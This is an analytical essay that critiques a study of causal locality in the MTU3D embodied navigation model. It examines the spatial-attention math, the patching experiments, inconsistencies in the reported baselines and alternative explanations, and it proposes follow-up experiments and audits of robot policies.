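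Suppose two objects have equal content scores and are 1 and 5 metres away, and only distance affects the spatial score. A coefficient of −1 gives the nearer object 40 times the weight of the farther one, while a coefficient of +1 gives the farther one only 1.4 times the weight of the nearer one. With any positive coefficient, the farther object gets less than twice the weight of the nearer one, because σ of a positive number is between .5 and 1.

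The model can use the angles to get around this limit. If the vertical angle is measured from the horizontal, its cosine is close to 1 for objects at similar heights, so the model can use it as a constant. With a coefficient of −5 on that cosine and +1 on distance, the farther object gets about 28 times the weight. The formula makes it easier to learn a preference for nearby objects, but it does not rule out a preference for farther ones.

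In Chen and colleagues' model, the coefficients depend on the sentence and the object. *3D-VisTA* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2023) kept the formula but replaced these coefficients with five learned ones that stay the same for every sentence and object once training ends. PQ3D took its spatial attention from 3D-VisTA, and MTU3D's layers follow PQ3D, so MTU3D probably uses this simpler form, though only its code could confirm that.

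If it does, the spatial score can't switch from favouring short distances to favouring long ones when the goal changes from "the chair closest to the door" to "the chair farthest from the door". The content scores would have to change instead, which they can do because the queries incorporate the goal before they exchange information.

Chen and colleagues also tested how much the five numbers help. They trained versions of their model to find described objects in ScanRefer, a set of room scans with written descriptions, and gave them the correct object labels. Accuracy was 59.1% without any spatial numbers, 60.3% with the angles, 63.9% with distance, and 63.9% with both. Two other ways of combining the same numbers with the attention scores gave 59.2% and 58.8%, about the same as leaving them out. A model given distances therefore may not benefit from them. The tests measured only final accuracy,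 so they also don't show where the successful version used the distances.

### The test on 30 rooms

Miyanishi and Morimura tested MTU3D on 30 rooms from ScanNet, a collection of 3D scans of real interiors. They used the saved object features from the first part of the model as input to the second. They counted an object as near if it was within a certain distance of the source, and the baseline was the share of all pairs of different objects that were that close.

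At the handoff, they set one object's features to zero and measured how much the objects' activations changed. They call this input patching, and it corrupts the input to the second part. They then used recovery patching in the four layers of what they call the unified encoder. These layers presumably choose the destination.

| Measurement | Near fraction | Compared with the baseline of .359 |
|---|---|---|
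| Attention weights, first layer | .438 | Above |
| Input patching at the handoff | .479 | Above |
| Attention weights, all four encoder layers | Shown only in a chart | Above |
| Jacobians, all four encoder layers | Shown only in a chart | Above |
| Recovery patching, all four encoder layers | Shown only in a chart | About equal |

The local effects at the handoff are modest. Input patching covered 19% of the distance between the baseline and the maximum score of 1, and attention patching covered 12%.

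Miyanishi and Morimura repeated the tests on other checkpoints of MTU3D. Input patching stayed local and recovery stayed near the baseline, so the contrast isn't specific to one set of weights. But the checkpoints may not be independent. MTU3D's training freezes the first part before training the second, and later fine-tunes the second part for particular tasks. Checkpoints from different stages of that process would share much of what they learned. A stronger control would be to train the whole model several times from different random starting weights.

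The effects also varied greatly between objects. In two rooms with 27 objects each, 73% to 95% of the movement was nearby when some objects were zeroed, but only 3% to 7% was nearby when others were zeroed. Miyanishi and Morimura chose these examples to show the extremes, so the examples don't indicate how common either pattern is.

Some of this variation may come from crowding. The radius was set for the whole room so that about five objects fell inside it on average. An object in a cluttered corner might have 12 of the 26 other objects within that radius, and an isolated object might have none. If distance made no difference, the first would score .46 and the second 0. Each score therefore needs its own baseline to show whether the model treats the two objects differently.

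### Details that change the interpretation

The paper is inconsistent about the size of the neighbourhood. The description of the experiment gives about seven near objects per room, but the caption for the two example rooms gives about five. With 26 other objects, the baseline would be .27 for seven neighbours and .19 for five. The reported .359 would fit seven neighbours in rooms of about 20 objects, or five in rooms of about 15. Both are possible averages over 30 rooms, but it matters whether all the tests used the same radius.

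The caption also gives two scores for each example as if they were the same measurement. For the objects with the most local effects, the first score is about .64 to .66 and the second is .73 to .95. For those with the least local effects, the first is about .00 and the second is about .03 to .07. We would expect these differences if only the higher score counted the zeroed object's own movement.

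That would matter for the main result, because the baseline counts only pairs of different objects. If the .479 includes the source, then 19% of the total movement occurring at the source would be enough to produce that score, even if the rest were spread without regard to distance. This is the same problem as in the puzzle experiments, and measuring the source's movement separately would resolve it.

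It is also unclear which output the experiment measured. One passage describes MTU3D as a 3D occupancy model that predicts scene structure, and the effect as a change in scene completion or occupancy prediction. The example rooms instead show movement in the activations. Zhu and colleagues' paper doesn't support the occupancy description. MTU3D keeps an occupancy map, which marks space as occupied, free or unknown, but uses it only to find frontiers. It is trained to predict the boxes, outlines, meanings and confidence scores of objects, and then to choose a destination.

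### Whether recursion explains the difference

Miyanishi and Morimura conclude that MTU3D has a spatial bias that "does not compound into causal locality through encoder depth". They did find causal locality in the recursive puzzle solvers HRM and TRM, so they suggest that those networks' shift from local to global computation depends on recursion, not on spatial attention alone.

However, the puzzle experiments added noise to an activation in an otherwise normal run. The closest equivalent in MTU3D is input patching, which also damages one site and measures the movement elsewhere. That test scored above the baseline without any recursion. The negative result comes from recovery patching, which Miyanishi and Morimura did not use on HRM or TRM, so the comparison changes both the method and the model.

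The puzzle scores may also come largely from the disturbed cell. Without that cell, the Sudoku effects were close to the baseline, much like recovery in MTU3D's encoder.

### Other explanations for the missing recovery

A weak preference for nearby objects can fade over several layers, as the earlier calculation showed. If every layer had the first layer's attention share of .438, and no layer carried the old activation forward, the share would fall to .37 after two layers and .36 after three. The printed formula for spatial self-attention in MTU3D leaves out the old activation, although the code may include it.

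Washing out can't explain the whole result. If the experimenter restores an object just before the last layer, its information passes between objects only once more. Recovery there should be about as local as that layer's attention, unless the content passed matters more than the attention weights. Yet recovery was near the baseline in all four layers. The interpretation of the input patching result also depends on where Miyanishi and Morimura measured the effect. A near fraction of .479 would be strong evidence against washing out if they measured it after all four layers, but would easily be consistent with it if they measured it after one.

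A less interesting possible explanation is the way recovery is measured. Suppose a room has 26 other objects, seven of them near the lamp. Zeroing the lamp's features moves each near object by 3 units and each distant one by 1, so the near objects account for 21 of the 40 units of movement, a fraction of .53. If the experimenter then restores the lamp's features before the first layer, every object recovers completely, because nothing else was damaged and the run is now identical to the clean one.

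If we add up the recovered movement in units, the near fraction is again .53. If we score each object by the proportion of its loss that was recovered, every object scores 1 and the near fraction is 7/26 = .27, the same as the baseline, even though the lamp affected its neighbours three times as much as distant objects. Miyanishi and Morimura give a formula for the noise test but not for recovery, so we can't tell whether this happened in their results.

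In the same example, if only one object was damaged and both tests used the same units, restoring that object before the first layer must give the same near fraction as input patching. A recovery score near the baseline at that point would mean that the tests differed in their units, the objects they damaged or the depth at which they intervened.

If the corruption damaged several objects, restoring one may have little effect, because a task such as finding "the chair next to the lamp" requires the model to recognise both objects. Redundancy is a less likely explanation, because it mainly hides effects in the corruption test, and local effects did appear in that test.

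Restoring an object's query in MTU3D can also understate the object's importance, because each layer reads the scene features again before the objects exchange information. If those features are still damaged, the next layer adds damaged information to the restored query. If only the query was damaged, the next layer may repair it even without the restoration.

A near fraction is also hard to interpret when the effect is small, because it doesn't show how much movement there was. If restoring an object changes almost nothing, small errors spread over the room can bring the score close to the baseline. For the puzzles, Miyanishi and Morimura used the loss of accuracy at the disturbed cell to identify such cases, but they don't report a similar check for MTU3D.

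The task may also require information about distant objects. MTU3D's training data include Nr3D, a set of sentences written to distinguish an object from at least one other of the same kind in the room. To pick the right chair, the model may have to compare chairs at opposite ends of the room. This could explain why the effects were not local, but it doesn't explain why the attention weights were local. The explanation would be convincing if recovery were local for goals such as "next to the window" and not for goals such as "farthest from the window". Miyanishi and Morimura don't break their results down by goal.

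The choice of radius alone is the least likely explanation. If every test used the same neighbourhoods, a poor choice should have affected input patching and attention as well. But a single radius can still hide effects that depend on direction. For example, a monitor may affect the keyboard in front of it but not the wall behind it, although both are equally close. Since spatial attention receives directions as well as distances, the effects should be plotted against both.

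### An experiment to separate the explanations

The *MTU3D Dataset* includes features saved from the first stage of training, so the features needed for a better test are public. An experimenter could use the same source objects in every test and intervene before each of the four layers. Some runs would replace the source's activation with that of a similar object in another room. Others would damage the source's features and then restore them, either alone or together with those of its neighbours. All runs would measure the movement of every object except the source, in the same units.

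Each room would also need at least two goals, one that depends on a nearby object and one that depends on a distant object. The explanations would then lead to different predictions.

| Explanation | What the experiment should find |
|---|---|
| The preference for near objects washes out | Replacing an object before the last layer has more local effects than replacing it before the first |
| The two tests used different measures | Corruption and recovery agree once both use the same units |
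| The computation needs several objects at once | Restoring a group brings back more than the sum of restoring each object alone |
| Damaged scene features undo the restoration | Recovery becomes local when the experimenter also restores those features |
| The goal requires distant objects | Effects are local for "next to" and not for "farthest" |

More than one of these could be true. Testing the claim about recursion also requires training one version of MTU3D with four separate layers and another that applies a single layer four times, until both find the goal equally often. If recursion creates causal locality, the second version's effects should be more local. A third version without the spatial score would show whether the built-in bias contributes anything.

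### Whether embodied systems use what they see

Measuring locality assumes that a system uses its view of the scene at all. MTU3D's evaluation includes a simple check of this assumption for embodied question answering, where an agent explores a building, a language model answers questions about it, and another language model grades the answers.

GPT-4 scored 35.5% when given only the questions, and 38.1% when it also received written descriptions of the agent's pictures. For LLaMA-2, an older open model, descriptions raised the score from 29.0% to 30.9%. GPT-4V, which can process pictures directly, scored 41.8%. Models could therefore get much of the score from the questions and general knowledge about buildings. GPT-4 and GPT-4V are different models, so the 6-point gap between them doesn't isolate the effect of the pictures. An experimenter could measure that effect by running the same model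 with the correct pictures, with no pictures, and with pictures of another building.

When MTU3D chose the route, GPT-4V's score rose only to 44.2%, but a score that also accounts for route length rose from 7.5% to 37.0%. MTU3D helped mainly by finding a much shorter route to the relevant views.

Some 3D language models use the same spatial attention as the navigation models. *An Embodied Generalist Agent in 3D World* (2023) presents LEO, which processes the objects in a scene with three layers of Chen and colleagues' design. It then passes the objects to a language model as tokens. Even if those three layers combined only neighbouring objects, the language model could combine distant ones, or ignore the objects and answer from the wording of the question. A test of LEO therefore has to measure its answers as well as the activations in its spatial layers.

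A useful test would keep the question fixed and move one object. If the question is whether the lamp is left of the sofa, moving the lamp to the other side should reverse the answer, while moving a plant elsewhere in the room should not. Swapping the objects' coordinates without changing their appearance would show whether the model's answer depends on their positions or only on what the objects are.

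An experiment with MTU3D's memory comes closer to testing what the agent relies on. Zhu and colleagues gave the agent a series of goals in the same building and, in one condition, erased the memory bank before each new goal.

| Type of goal | Success with memory erased | Success with memory kept |
|---|---|---|
| Object category | 10.5% | 52.6% |
| Description | 28.6% | 71.4% |
| Photograph | 26.7% | 60.0% |

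The agent clearly used what it had seen on earlier searches, much of which was probably out of view when it received the next goal. The samples may have been small, since the percentages are consistent with groups as small as 19, 7 and 15 goals, but the differences are large. The test erased everything at once, so it doesn't show how much the agent relied on nearby or distant objects. Erasing only the stored objects within a given distance, or only those beyond it, would show that.

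### Finding the part that controls the robot

Even a perfect map of causal locality in MTU3D would explain little about how the robot avoids obstacles. In simulation, the network only chooses a destination, and a separate program calculates the shortest path to it. The network doesn't choose again until the agent arrives, so its attention layers can't respond if a chair blocks the way.

Zhu and colleagues also ran MTU3D on a real robot in a home, a corridor and a meeting room, without further training, and report that it reached its targets. These trials show that the whole system can work outside simulation, but not which nearby objects the network used. Auditing the network could involve checking whether it chose the right destination and based that choice on the right information. An audit of collision safety would have to examine the planner and the robot's other sensors.

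In PQ3D's navigation agent, object queries feed a recurrent network that learned to control the agent over 100 million steps in simulated homes, so an object's activation can directly affect the next movement. The benchmark counts a run as successful if the agent stops close enough to the target within 500 steps. An agent could succeed by following familiar room layouts, so success alone doesn't show that it turned because of the obstacle in front of it.

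Suppose an agent turns 20 degrees to get around a chair. When an experimenter removes the chair and reruns the same step, the agent turns only 2 degrees. When the experimenter instead removes a similar chair behind the agent, it turns 19 degrees. This is good evidence that the turn depended on the chair in the way. If the agent had still turned 19 degrees after the first removal, the turn would have depended mostly on something else, even if the chair had received most of the attention.

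Robot policies that map camera images directly to actions pose a further problem because their sites are usually image patches, and distance in the picture can be very different from distance in the room. A cup half a metre from the camera and a door four metres away may occupy adjacent patches, so an effect that spreads from one to the other would look local in the image. The experimenter needs the depth of each patch to calculate a meaningful near fraction. Miyanishi and Morimura mention OpenVLA as an example of such a policy but did not test one.

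The camera also moves, so an object now near the gripper may have been at the edge of the picture a second ago. A policy with memory can therefore use information that entered at a different patch. For manipulation, contact may define the neighbourhood better than distance. For example, a robot closing a jar needs to relate the lid to that jar, but a second jar a centimetre away may be irrelevant.

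### When local use is desirable

A system that always used nearby information would often perform worse. The simplest way to explore a building is to go to the nearest frontier, regardless of what the agent is looking for. Zhu and colleagues compared this rule with MTU3D, which can choose a more distant frontier if the goal is more likely to be there. After six exploration steps, MTU3D had found the goal in 50.0% of runs, compared with 33.3% for the nearest-frontier rule.

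Whether using information locally is desirable therefore depends on the decision. Choosing a destination may require information about the whole building, while the next half metre of movement should depend heavily on what is in the way. In manipulation, a small grip correction should depend on the contact between the gripper and the object, but choosing which cup to pick up may depend on an instruction about the far end of the table.

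Miyanishi and Morimura suggest training models with separate objectives for these scales. A navigation model could have one training loss for avoiding collisions and another for matching parts of its route. A manipulation model could learn corrections at the point of contact separately from the relations between objects that define its goal. They also suggest penalties to encourage effects at the right scale. They did not train such a model, so it is unknown whether these losses would improve safety or even produce the intended pattern.

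A loss based directly on the near fraction would be risky. A model could raise its near fraction by becoming less sensitive to distant objects that should affect its action or, if the measure included the source, by keeping a disturbance where it began. Neither change would make the model respond more to an obstacle. It would be safer to specify the behaviour, as interchange intervention training does, by choosing pairs of scenes in which a particular object should or should not change the action. The designer would need enough pairs to cover exceptions, such as a distant door about to open into the robot's path.
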